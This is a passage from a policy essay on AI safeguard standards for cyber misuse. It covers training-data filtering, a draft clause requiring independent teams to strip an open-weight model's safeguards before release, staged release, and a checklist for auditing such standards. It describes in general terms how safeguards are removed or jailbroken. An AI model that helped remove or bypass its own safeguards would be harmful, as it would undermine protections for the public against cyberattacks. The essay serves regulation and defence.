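The strongest result comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, which cannot easily recover what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). But Casper and colleagues note that such a model could still answer questions about biological threats if given a document containing the answer. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for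 hacking, the harm in this draft, where attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge.

#### Moving the duty before release

Clauses 3 to 5 assume that the developer controls access, so an open-weight version needs a different main clause:

> Before publishing a model's weights, the developer shall give them to *three* independent teams, each with *$100,000* to remove the safeguards and make the model as useful as possible for cyberattacks. The developer shall not publish the weights if any resulting model gives substantially more help than the tools that were publicly available on *1 January 2027*.

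The clause requires testing the model that attackers could make, which may be far more dangerous than the one the developer publishes. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since reported them for its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. Thinking Machines trained versions that comply with harmful requests and concluded that these versions added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

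That comparison is fair for one release, since nobody can withdraw the existing models, but over several releases it can hide a large increase. If five developers each publish a model that is 10 percent more helpful to attackers than the last, the fifth is 61 percent more helpful than the starting point (1.1^5 = 1.61), though each developer could call its own increase small. The draft therefore fixes the date of the comparison. The regulator should move the date forward only when it finds that defenders have adapted to the newer tools.

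Developers can also release a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint proposal by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models into three zones. Green models can be released openly straight away, yellow ones need restricted or gradual access, and red ones stay unpublished. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. A standard could require *90 days* of hosted access before the weights are published, during which the original clauses would apply. This would give defenders a little time. The UK institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

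After publication, the remaining duties fall mostly on others. Sites that distribute models could remove versions advertised as having no safeguards, and companies that host a downloaded model for the public could comply with the clauses for hosted models. Casper and colleagues warn that distribution sites already struggle to find models that break their rules. The original developer should still have to publish warnings and fix the flaw in its next release.

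This version would sometimes prevent a developer from publishing a useful model. Researchers could not study it freely, and hospitals or banks could not run it on their own machines. Developers in other countries might publish equally capable models anyway, and the rule would then cause these losses while adding little safety. These are reasons to set the limit high and agree on it internationally, but not to rely on a repair deadline that no developer could meet.

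### Auditing a standard written by others

The UK AI Security Institute has published a template of questions for judging how a developer evaluates its safeguards. Someone auditing the standard itself can start by inventing a bypass, as above, and writing down who must act at each stage and by when. Any blank is a gap in the standard. The questions below help find less obvious gaps.

| Question | Warning sign |
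|---|---|
| Which harm and which users does it cover? | It forbids "harmful content" and does not define it. |
| Who must act when a user gets round the safeguard? | It binds only the user, or binds a developer that no longer controls the model. |
| Can a developer replace a named measure that has stopped working? | The measure is in the statute and has no expiry date. |
| Does the test allow for attackers who adapt? | The limit is a pass rate on a fixed set of questions. |
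| What does it say about the testers? | It leaves out their skill, time, tools or access. |
| Does it limit false refusals? | Each safeguard has its own cap, and nobody adds them up. |
| Does anyone test the product that people use? | The developer chooses the version and knows the testers' accounts. |
| When does the repair deadline start? | It starts when the developer confirms the bypass, or the rule only says "promptly". |
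| Who decides how serious a bypass is? | The developer has the final say, or may cite other jailbroken models. |
| Is a developer better off not knowing? | Every bypass it reports is a breach, and the ones it never looked for cost nothing. |
| Can outsiders test and report safely? | The law protects them from lawsuits but they can still lose their accounts for good. |
| What does a breach cost? | The expected penalty is smaller than the cost of complying. |
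| Who can change the figures? | Only the legislature can, or the regulator can tighten them but never loosen them. |
| How will anyone know whether it worked? | Nobody measured how hard the safeguards were to bypass before the rule began. |
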